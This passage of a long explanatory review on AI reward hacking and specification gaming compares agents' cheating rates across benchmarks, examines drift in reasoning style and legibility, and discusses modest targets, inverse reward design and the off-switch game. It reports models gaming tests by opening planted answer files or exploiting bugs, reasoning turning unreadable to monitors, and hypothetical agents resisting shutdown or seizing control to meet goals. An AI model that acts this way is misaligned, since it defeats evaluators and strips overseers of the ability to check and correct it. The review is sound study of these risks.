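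OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest hacking rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Each model had 125 runs, so 0.8% is about one hack and the uncertainty is large. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. In the report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to hack many times a day. An agent that meets 50 a day would hack about twice in a five-day week at 0.8%, twice a day at 4.1%, and 31 times a day at 62.8%.

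Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, had found much higher rates in September. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, tested nine agents in ten categories of work, and the overall rates ranged from 11.2% to 77.9%. Some models were in both sets of tests:

| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | between 0.7% and 9.5% | 47% |
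| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 48.8% (nine categories) |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

The two sets of tests give roughly the same ranking of which models game more, but different rates of gaming, partly because they count different things. In most CheatBench categories, the researchers plant a clue that leads to an answer the agent isn't supposed to use. For example, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image file contains a pointer to the coordinates. Noticing the pointer is allowed, but trying to open the file with the coordinates counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails. The rule is usually implicit. The prompt might describe the task as a contest of geographical skill without forbidding the agent to look up the answer. Explicitly reminding the agent to do its own work, or not to cheat, often lowered the cheating rate substantially,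 though one model's rate rose with one of the reminders.

CheatBench also contains very hard tasks, such as proving an unproved mathematical conjecture. The harder a task is, the more an agent gains by cheating. A guaranteed cheat raises the agent's success rate by 5 percentage points if honest work succeeds 95% of the time, and by 100 if honest work never succeeds. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied the difficulty of games by giving models fewer guesses in a word game, more discs in the Tower of Hanoi or a more thoroughly shuffled sliding puzzle. For most models and games, hacking rose with difficulty.

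Cheating also depends on the software around a model, often called its harness, which gives the model its tools and passes on their results. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases on average with its own company's harness, but in 96.6% with a general-purpose one. Changing a single sentence in a task can also make a big difference. A chess task originally asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, which could sound like permission to use a chess program. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to demonstrate chess ability against other players.

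The averages also hide differences between tasks. GPT-6 Astra never cheated in the software engineering or drawing categories, but always did in one that required tedious calculations without code. Roth and colleagues also found that a model's behaviour in one setting doesn't predict its behaviour in another. In their games, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden file containing the solution, but it exploited a planted bug in 28% of cases. An overall rate therefore depends heavily on which opportunities to cheat the testers include. None of these tests would detect a gradual drift in wording or readability, because they count only particular actions.

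Other tests give lower figures. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in July that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. On the institute's cybersecurity tasks, the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% to 13.9% for 13 models using software tools.

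### Are the tests realistic enough?

Most of these figures come from situations that researchers designed to encourage exploitation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 earlier studies, checking whether each measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that behaviour, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. The review rated the evidence on reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. That evidence came from two studies in which hacking was rare, and nobody had confirmed that it would emerge in natural conditions.

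The review appeared in October 2026, but its search for studies ended in August 2025, so it doesn't assess the newer experiments. The claim that hacking is rare no longer holds in general, given rates of 96% in Countdown-Code and 78% in CheatBench. The concern about artificial settings is harder to dismiss, because a planted file containing the answer is unusual in real work and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

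Phan and colleagues found that agents that said they suspected an honesty test did not cheat less. This is somewhat reassuring, although an agent can suspect a test without writing it down. Models also entered real outside systems during tests in 2026, so the behaviour also occurs outside simulations.

### What the differences between models imply

All the models in these tests were heavily optimised, and within each test they had the same opportunities to game the score. Yet Gray Swan's highest rate of gaming is almost 80 times its lowest, which suggests that optimising an incomplete score does not automatically lead to gaming. Training on such a score can favour moving a free variable, but whether a system does so also depends on what it tries during training and which of those attempts its developers reward.

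More capable systems don't consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. Pan and colleagues found that stronger agents often gamed more, and in CheatBench two older models found fewer of the planted clues and used fewer of those they found. But in SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests. In AISI's tests, cheating was unrelated to ability, and according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the institute thinks that training and alignment matter more. These findings are compatible because a stronger system is better at finding loopholes but also better at doing the task honestly, for example by writing a working compiler instead of relying on a table of answers.

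Cheating rates can fall sharply between successive models from the same company. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 48.8% of cases across nine CheatBench categories, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 11% of cases in the same nine. In Gray Swan's tests, the rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1%. Neither comparison identifies the cause, which could be better training, greater ability or both. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planned. Opus 5.5 didn't cheat at all in five of the ten categories, but it still tried to cheat in 62% of cases on the mathematical research problems, where honest success was least likely.

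## What happens to the style and readability of text that the reward ignores?

Rewards for language models usually depend on only part of a text. For example, a reward for correct answers to maths problems doesn't depend on the vocabulary, the language of the working, or whether anyone can follow it. These are free variables, and training can change them for three reasons.

The style of a model's text can change during training for three reasons, even if nobody meant to reward the change. The reward may favour it by accident. If a reward model gives slightly higher scores to answers with exclamation marks, for example, training will add exclamation marks. The change may also be useful, as when a model writes longer working because that gets more sums right. Or a feature may drift at random because nothing holds it in place.

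To see how chance could do this, suppose a model starts half its answers with "Okay", which doesn't affect whether they are right. It writes eight answers to a problem, four right and four wrong, and four of the eight start with "Okay". The chance that those four split evenly between right and wrong answers is only 51%. If three of them happen to be right, training makes "Okay" more common, because it raises the probability of the words in right answers and lowers that of the words in wrong ones. The next problem may make "Okay" less common. Over thousands of problems these changes mostly cancel out, whereas the changes from an accidental reward keep going in the same direction.

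Researchers can test each of these explanations. If the reward accidentally favours a feature, texts with that feature should score higher than similar texts without it. If the feature is useful, removing it should lower accuracy. If it drifts at random, it should differ between separate training runs.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a change in ChatGPT's vocabulary to its source. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the company wasn't especially alarmed at the time.

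The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

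Goblins suit a playful style, so the instructions explain some of this, but not why the habit kept growing from one version to the next. OpenAI compared responses that a model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses that mentioned the creatures.

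The reward accidentally encouraged goblins rather than merely ignoring them. The designers wanted playfulness, not goblins in particular, but the score they used to measure it rose when goblins appeared. A video site has a similar measurement problem when it counts hours of video that play with nobody watching.

OpenAI had applied that reward only in the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. This can happen because a network uses the same weights for every personality. It can also happen because developers reuse a model's responses as examples when they fine-tune later models. If those examples mention goblins, the next model mentions them more often, and its responses add more such examples. The company found many mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, although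 most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to the coding agent Codex that suppressed the words.

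### Does written reasoning stay informative?

Developers can read a reasoning model's working to check how it reached its answer, or whether it was planning to cheat. If they reward only the final answer, the working affects the reward only through its effect on that answer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in this way on 40 kinds of puzzle. Before and after training, they measured whether a reader could get the answer from the model's reasoning, and whether the reasoning affected the answer at all. To test whether a reader could get the answer, they had a second model answer from the reasoning alone, with any explicit statement of the answer removed, and then again with the question added. If adding the question changed the second model's answer, the reasoning was missing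 something. To test whether the reasoning affected the answer, they cut it off at successive points and checked how much the probability of Qwen's final answer changed.

Reasoning became less sufficient for a reader on 17 of the 40 tasks and less important to the answer on 19. Both measures reliably improved on the tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

The likely explanation is that the model didn't need written reasoning for many of the puzzles. When Yu and colleagues trained it to answer directly, it did about as well or better on the tasks where both measures had ended up low. In one task, rearranging a table of numbers, its accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On geometry problems, it learned to write down slopes and equations, which helped it find the answer and helped readers follow its reasoning.

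A free variable can therefore remain stable while it is useful. Once the reasoning stops being useful, nothing in the reward keeps it informative. A small amount of training on good worked examples beforehand raised both measures, so the starting point also matters.

### Passages that nobody can read

Some models have gone further and written reasoning that barely resembles language. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Ten were reasoning models, and six of those were versions of Claude. The other four reasoning models all sometimes wrote illegible passages, then returned to clear prose for the final answer. In one such passage, DeepSeek's R1 was working on a chemistry problem about benzyne and wrote that "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D".

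Illegible passages were more common late in the reasoning and on harder questions. DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, almost never produced them, which suggests that reinforcement learning caused them.

Jose then tested whether the strange passages were useful. The model for this test was QwQ, an open reasoning model. Jose cut off its reasoning where a grader, GPT-4o, first scored a passage as illegible, and made QwQ answer at once from the legible part. It gave 36% more wrong answers, so a model with 50 wrong answers would then have had 68. (The abstract of an earlier version of the study gives the result as a 53% fall in accuracy.)

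A second test suggested the opposite. Jose collected 100 answers from QwQ to each question and measured the correlation between the legibility of the reasoning and the correctness of the answer. It averaged 0.061, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Answers that followed illegible reasoning were not right more often, as they should have been if illegible text were a more powerful way to reason.

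Jose favours an explanation that combines random drift with usefulness. Reinforcement learning strengthens everything in a successful answer, including words that contributed nothing. The model may then come to depend on those words as cues for its next step, even though they contain no reasoning.

Readers of Jose's post objected to the first test because cutting the text at the first illegible passage also removes any sensible reasoning that comes later, so accuracy would fall even if every strange word were useless. The model must also answer from the middle of an unfinished argument, which it rarely does in training. As a better test, one commenter proposed deleting only the nonsense, training the model on the edited reasoning until it is used to the change, and then measuring accuracy. The commenter predicted a loss of at most 3%. Jose expected a larger loss for the most illegible models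 but hadn't run the experiment. The original test gave similar results when it was repeated with passages a tenth as long, so that each cut removed less of the legible text.

There was a more basic problem with the results for R1. Its weights are public, so many companies run copies of it, and Jose had used a copy run by a company called Targon. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reran the experiment with a copy run by another company, Novita, and reported the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026):

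| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Answers scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Right answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No reasoning from the second copy scored above 5, and the three samples that scored 5 were merely clumsy. On the questions where the first copy had been least legible, the first copy gave wrong answers 78% of the time and the second 48%, so the first copy was probably faulty. In the comments, Jose accepted that badly configured servers had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Much of R1's garbled text therefore did not come from training.

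*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes another attempt, which also failed to reproduce the R1 result but did reproduce the QwQ result. Even that result is hard to interpret. Other models given the same instructions disagreed with GPT-4o about which passages were illegible. GPT-4o also tended to give high illegibility scores when QwQ's reasoning changed direction several times or switched into Chinese, although almost all the Chinese passages made sense in context. In another test, QwQ did better when it started from reasoning that GPT-4o had marked as less legible, but the advantage disappeared after controlling for length.

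A faulty copy can't explain every case, because Apollo Research and METR, which test AI systems, have seen phrases such as "parted disclaim marinade" in the reasoning of OpenAI's own models. But OpenAI doesn't publish that reasoning, so others can't repeat tests like Jose's on it.

### Trying to produce illegible reasoning

In January 2026, researchers published the results of trying to make small models reason illegibly. They used Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights that had been trained on R1's answers. The main task was school arithmetic, and another language model rated the text's readability.

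One set of experiments tested four strengths of the KL penalty, which lowers the reward when a model's text moves away from its starting behaviour, and four strengths of its opposite, a bonus for moving away. With the bonus, the models often solved the problem correctly in plain language and then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks. This was the easiest way to earn the bonus, because text added after the solution can't make it wrong.

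The bonus didn't always have this effect. Raising the temperature during training makes a model choose unlikely words more often. At a low temperature of 0.3, models with a bonus of 0.05 still wrote normal solutions after two passes through the training problems. As with hacking, training can only strengthen strange text that the model sometimes produces.

Raising the temperature to 1.5 and adding a small reward for unpredictable text did more damage. Nonsense words appeared in the middle of the working, while accuracy stayed level or improved. The nonsense did not seem to affect the rest of the working, and the necessary steps remained readable around it. At a temperature of 1.3, or without the extra reward, the same arithmetic problems produced little or no nonsense.

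This drift looks only partly random. Several of the same words, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", turned up in separate runs started from different random numbers. If the drift were purely random, each run would have produced different words, so something in the starting model or the task must have favoured these.

The researchers also tried to force compressed reasoning by setting a token budget. With a budget of 50, one model learned to use almost exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped doing useful calculations. The researchers never obtained reasoning that was both unreadable and useful, but this is weak evidence about larger models, which do harder work and train for much longer.

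### Switching languages

Training can also change which language a model reasons in. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and a required layout. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

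When training the final R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency term to the reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. In DeepSeek's test on a smaller model, language consistency declined steadily during training without this term and stayed stable with it. Accuracy with the term was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in coding.

The small loss in coding suggests that mixing languages was somewhat useful, since preventing random drift should not hurt performance. This isn't strong evidence, because any additional reward gives the model something else to learn and may slightly reduce accuracy.

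Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, found little language mixing when the question was in English or Chinese and much more when it was in Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese. Mixing also increased with difficulty. On a scale where 0 means a single language throughout, one model's score rose from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.39 on college mathematics. The final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question.

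The researchers then limited which scripts the models could use while reasoning. Restricting three models to the Latin alphabet raised their accuracy on Hindi questions by between 44% and 115% compared with unrestricted reasoning. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese questions, accuracy was lowest when the models had to use the question's own script. Reasoning in a language that is common in a model's training data is therefore useful. Mixing languages may not help in itself, since allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one of them. These results don't explain why a model would switch to Chinese in the middle of an English problem.

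*Think Natively* (2025) describes training a model to reason in the language of the question, with a reward for doing so. When the researchers left that reward out, accuracy went up and the model answered every question in English. This is the clearest example of a free variable in text going to an extreme, as Russell described. People who asked in another language had an obvious interest in getting a reply in that language, but training without the reward traded this away for a better score.

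*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports the same shift towards the language that dominated a model's earlier training, but with severe performance losses in languages with little training data. So switching languages may help on some questions without being the best outcome for every language.

### Longer and shorter answers

R1-Zero's reasoning also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although its reward didn't depend on length. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. After about 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. Many people took the growth as a sign that the model was learning to check its work, which would mean that its reasoning grew because the extra length was useful.

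Another cause of the growth was a bias towards length in GRPO, the training method that DeepSeek used. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. GRPO has the model write several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of four answers are right, the right ones get a score of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The method then divides each answer's score by its length and applies the result to every token in it. Each token therefore gets −0.005 in a wrong answer of 200 tokens, but only −0.0005 in one of 2,000 tokens.

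Each token in a long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty, so wrong answers tend to grow. Each token in a short right answer gets more credit, which favours short right answers. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of length. The formula that turned rewards into changes to the weights introduced the length bias by accident, much as Adam shifts a language model's average logit although the loss doesn't depend on it.

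When Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the division by length, answers still got longer while the reward was rising, but they no longer kept growing once the reward rose more slowly. Wrong answers became much shorter, and accuracy held up. The researchers also checked five public versions of PPO, an older training method, and found the same division in all of them. They found that the model DeepSeek built R1-Zero from wrote words like "wait" and "aha" before any reinforcement learning, and that in R1-Zero such words didn't necessarily go with higher accuracy.

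Answers can also become shorter. In experiments reported in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), GRPO made a model's answers longer, while a related method, GSPO, made them shorter under otherwise identical conditions. GSPO also divides by length, but it ignores some answers whose probability has already changed a lot, and in practice it ignores more wrong answers than right ones. The right answers then dominate training, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones among them.

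Multiplying each answer's contribution by its length cancelled the bias. A model with 30 billion weights then wrote 11,014 tokens per answer on average instead of 6,757, and its accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition was 76.3% instead of 59.2%. Length also depended on the training problems. Under GSPO, answers got shorter on one set of problems but longer when the researchers added a set that needed more complex reasoning. The reward penalised answers close to the maximum length, so length wasn't completely free, but the penalty was the same for both methods.

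Longer answers can be less accurate. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained several versions of the same models with different length penalties. One model got 24.7% of competition problems right when it used about 6,600 tokens per answer, but 19.5% when it was trained without a penalty and used more than 12,000. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length, though for another model the version without a penalty was as good as any.

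Longer reasoning seems to have two opposite effects. Nohara and colleagues found that with longer reasoning, the most common answer was right on more problems, but more of the individual answers differed from it. Such differences can keep accuracy low even when the most common answer is right. For example, if a model answers a problem ten times and gives the right answer four times and six different wrong answers once each, its accuracy is only 40%. Some growth in length is therefore useful, but length can still grow past the point where it helps.

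Reasoning can also nearly disappear. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested rewards based on the probability that a model assigns to a reference answer. When the researchers used the logarithm of that probability as the reward on tasks without a checkable answer, the reasoning shrank to about 10 tokens and never recovered. On tasks with checkable answers, it shrank at first and then grew back. Shorter reasoning was correlated with higher reward early in training, which suggests that the reward favoured short reasoning by accident, but the researchers say they cannot fully explain the effect.

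### How far each case supports the claim

| Feature | What happened | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Creature words in ChatGPT | Rose well above their earlier rate | Accidental reward |
| How informative the reasoning is | Fell on 17 of 40 tasks, improved where accuracy rose most | Not needed for the answer, so nothing held it |
| Garbled passages in R1 | Mostly vanished on another company's servers | A fault in running the model |
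| Garbled passages in QwQ | Reproduced, but partly readable Chinese | Unknown |
| Language of reasoning | Moved towards English or Chinese, once completely | Usefulness |
| Length of answers | Grew or shrank, depending on method and data | Usefulness and accidental reward |

Only two of these changes came close to the limit of what is possible. One model answered every question in English, and another's reasoning shrank to about 10 tokens. The other changes are extreme only if that means far from what was usual before. The creature words are also a poor example of a variable that the objective leaves out, because the reward did depend on them, even if its designers didn't know it.

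It is as hard to explain why some features of the text stayed the same as why others changed. Claude's reasoning was legible throughout Jose's tests, but this could be due to the examples it learned from or, as Jose suggests, to less reinforcement learning for long reasoning than other leading models had. R1's reasoning is readable on a properly configured server, but DeepSeek had fine-tuned it on thousands of readable examples and rewarded it for keeping to one language. R1-Zero, which had neither, produced reasoning that was harder to read.

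## Would a modest target or a cautious agent avoid the problem?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has shown that uncertainty can push even a system with a modest target towards extremes. A modest target asks for a set amount of something instead of as much as possible. It is an obvious remedy for cases like the racing boat, which went round in circles because every target it hit added points, without limit. The website that only had to reach a revenue of 8 was certain to reach it, but real systems rarely have that certainty.

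### Asking for exactly 15 minutes

Suppose the delivery robot should take 15 minutes over each trip. If a trip takes *v* minutes, the reward is −(*v* − 15)². The best possible reward is 0, and a trip of 13 or 17 minutes earns −4. Averaged over many trips, the reward splits into two terms:

average reward = −(variance of *v*) − (average of *v* − 15)²

The robot can bring the second term to zero by choosing a route that takes 15 minutes on average, but crowds and traffic lights make some trips longer than others. If the standard deviation is 2 minutes, the variance is 2² = 4 and the average reward is −4. Cutting the standard deviation to 0.1 would raise the average reward to −0.01. The target for *v* is ordinary, but the reward favours a variance close to zero, which is extreme for a busy city. The robot would get a higher average reward by arriving a minute late on average with a standard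 deviation of 0.1 (−1.01) than by arriving on time on average with a standard deviation of 2 (−4).

The harm depends on how the robot reduces the variation. It could set off early and wait round the corner, which would bother nobody, or it could drive straight at pedestrians so that they jump out of its way. In Armstrong's own example, an AI that has to make 15 widgets could build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers and remove any people who might interfere.

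Squaring the error isn't essential to the argument, because any reward that peaks at 15 penalises spread around 15. Designers might therefore try a flat range, with a reward of 1 for any trip between 13 and 17 minutes and 0 for any other. If trip times follow a bell curve centred on 15, the two rewards compare like this:

| Standard deviation (minutes) | Average reward with a peak at 15 | Trips outside 13 to 17 minutes |
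|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | 32% |
| 1 | −1 | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.006% |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | practically none |

The flat range weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. If the standard deviation of the trip time is 2, the robot misses the range on almost a third of its trips, so it still gains a lot from controlling its surroundings. If the standard deviation is 0.5, it misses the range on about one trip in 16,000 and has almost nothing to gain. The incentive disappears only if the trip time can never leave the range.

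Both versions also have an advantage over maximising, because they limit what the robot can gain. With the peak, the robot can gain at most 4 points per trip by reducing variation, and it gets 3 of them by halving the standard deviation. In Armstrong's example, an AI that has to make as many widgets as possible could go from 15 to 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry. But even a small gain is enough to move a free variable if the objective doesn't penalise moving it.

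A different kind of target gives no reward for lower variance. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, designed an agent whose goal applies to the average result and not to each outcome. If the average trip has to take between 13 and 17 minutes, a standard deviation of 2 minutes is as good as one of 0.1 minutes. The agent doesn't maximise anything. If one route takes 12 minutes on average and another takes 20, it can reach an average of 15 by taking the shorter one with 62.5% probability. After each step, it works out which averages to aim for from there.

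There are usually many policies that meet such a goal, so designers can choose one that favours cautious actions. They have to do so explicitly, because the goal doesn't constrain anything it leaves out. If the goal is an average trip of 15 minutes, for example, a 5-minute trip and a 25-minute trip together meet it, and so do 15-minute trips that pass within 5 centimetres of pedestrians. The method also needs an accurate model of the agent's surroundings, and its guarantee covers only a finite model in which no situation recurs.

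A system given a modest target may also fail to keep to it. *BioBlue* (2025) tested language models on long-running tasks, including some in which they had to keep a quantity near a set level and received less reward the further it moved from that level in either direction. The models often did well at first, then drifted towards increasing a single quantity without limit, long before their context windows were full.

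### Caution about the world

Uncertainty can also make an agent more careful. According to *AGI is likely to be cautious*, an agent would set free variables to extreme values only if it knew its environment perfectly. Its example is an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Before converting the solar system into paperclips, the AI would have to consider that its understanding of physics might be wrong, or that a distant civilisation might notice the project and destroy it. The AI would therefore gather knowledge first and avoid anything it couldn't undo.

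Suppose an irreversible plan will make 100 million paperclips if the AI's physics is right and none if it is wrong, while a safer plan will make 60 million either way. If the AI is 90% sure of its physics, the irreversible plan makes 90 million on average. Checking the physics first reduces output by 5 million but lets the AI choose the better plan, which gives an average of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 − 5, or 91 million, so the AI checks. If it is 95% sure, acting at once averages 95 million and checking first averages 93 million, so it acts without checking.

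The post's author also argued that textbook optimisation is a poor model here because it can try any value of a variable and then go back. A real agent can't undo some changes, such as the Earth falling into a black hole, so it should keep its options open. The author suspected that extreme values are more often irreversible than moderate ones, but admitted that this step was loosely argued.

Commenters replied that caution can require extreme actions. A telescope powerful enough to detect distant threats might take much of the Earth's resources, and the AI would try to make sure nobody could switch it off in the meantime. It could take control of the planet without killing anyone and decide later what to do with people. The author had already conceded some of this, and suggested that an AI might treat the loss of humanity as reversible if it stored our DNA, in which case caution would only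 delay the harm.

A more common problem is that caution about the world protects only what the objective includes. In the gridworld where the quickest route pushes a box permanently into a corner, the agent can predict exactly what will happen to the box and still push it, because the box isn't in its reward. Better predictions or more caution about uncertain outcomes would not change that. For caution to help, the agent would have to treat its reward as possibly incomplete.

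### Doubt about the objective

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, gave an agent this kind of doubt. The agent treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, a robot must reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Its designer tests it on maps with dirt and grass but never thinks of lava, so the reward doesn't mention it.

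An ordinary robot treats lava as harmless if the written reward has no penalty for it. With inverse reward design, the robot considers many possible true rewards and estimates how well each one explains the designer's choice of written reward. A true reward explains that choice well if the written reward leads to behaviour on the training maps that scores highly under that true reward. The penalty for grass is informative because the training maps included grass. But they had no lava, so a true reward with a huge penalty for lava fits as well as one with no penalty, and the robot remains as unsure about lava as it was before it saw the written reward.

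The robot must then use this uncertainty when it plans. Suppose each step loses the robot 1 point. A six-step route crosses one square of lava, and a ten-step route avoids it. The robot assigns equal probability to the lava being worth −10, 0 or +10 points. A robot that plans with the average value, 0, scores the short route at −6 and the long one at −10, so it crosses the lava. A robot that plans for the worst case scores the short route at −16, so it takes the long one. Uncertainty therefore protects the omitted variable here only when the agent is also averse to risk.

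In the experiments, robots that planned this way largely avoided lava on new maps, while robots that took the reward literally often crossed it. The method also helped when two sensors that had agreed throughout training disagreed on the new maps, as the robot then went to the target that both recognised.

The researchers also tried a harder version in which the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. The robot still avoided lava when the reward depended directly on those measurements. Every method did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

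This protection has several limits:

- The robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold.
- The rewards it considers must include something close to the true one. A robot that never considers that lava might matter can't be unsure about it.
- The method protects what was missing from training, not everything the designer overlooked. If the training rooms had contained vases and the reward ignored them, the robot would have taken this as evidence that broken vases don't matter.

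### Asking before acting

An agent can also resolve its doubts by watching or asking people. In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simple version in which a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person stop it.

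Suppose the delivery robot finds a quicker route that passes pedestrians at 5 centimetres. It assigns a 95% probability to people not minding, which would make the route worth 1 point, and a 5% probability to them minding, which would make it worth −10. Taking the route without asking is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10, or 0.45 on average. If the robot first asks someone who always answers correctly, it takes the route only when nobody minds, which is worth 0.95 on average. Asking is therefore better, even though the robot is already 95% sure that the route is fine. The written objective still omits the distance to pedestrians, but the robot now has a reason to find out whether it matters.

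The paper proves that, with a perfectly rational person, asking is never worse than acting alone, and is better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out well or badly. The advantage shrinks as the person makes more mistakes. In the example, if the person gives the wrong answer more than about 34% of the time, the robot does better by not asking. If the robot is certain that nobody minds, any chance of a mistaken refusal makes it go ahead alone.

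Ignoring a shutdown order is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But the same reasoning lets a wrongly confident machine overrule an adult. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers disagree about whether ignoring a shutdown order from someone likely to be mistaken is desirable or a flaw.

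*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that a robot's willingness to overrule a person is a bug, because programmers also make mistakes. In its example, plan A is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to a person, and plan B is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the robot's code turns the −50 into +54. A robot with this error prefers plan A whatever the person says. The person therefore loses 50 points in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can ever gain from the robot.

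Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to lose by obeying. Programming it to obey without weighing up the order lets the person gain 0.9 on average, but only if the robot can't avoid receiving the order. A robot's uncertainty within its model therefore doesn't protect people from errors in the model itself.

An uncertain agent can also stop deferring to people. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that, besides obeying or ignoring people, it can avoid being switched off, learn all it can about their wishes, and then act on its own conclusions. An agent that expects to reach that last stage may resist shutdown from the start. This would do little harm if the agent learned people's wishes correctly, but designers want an off switch mainly in case it learns them incorrectly, for instance because it started with the wrong set of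 possibilities.

People may also lack the consistent preferences that an assistance game assumes. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that these games allow for doubt about which utility function (a numerical ranking of all outcomes) a person has, but not about whether the person has one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows how this assumption can mislead a machine. Someone faced with two options they can't compare may choose differently on different days. The machine then treats the person as unreliable and has less reason to defer to them.

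Benavoli and colleagues also proved that, when people reason imperfectly, a machine will stay under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what they want. Most reward models used to train language models give only a single score. If an answer is correct but garbled, that score doesn't show whether raters were indifferent to the garbling or had never seen garbled answers.

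*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly while the person's preferences change. All of those preferences are set before the first round, so the assistant can't influence them, whereas a website that recommends content may well influence what its users want.

In the off-switch game, the person also knows how good the plan is. If the delivery robot's request shows only a line on a map and an arrival time, nobody will notice the 5 centimetres. People's answers can protect an omitted variable only if the questions include it.

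### What if the system isn't pursuing its reward?

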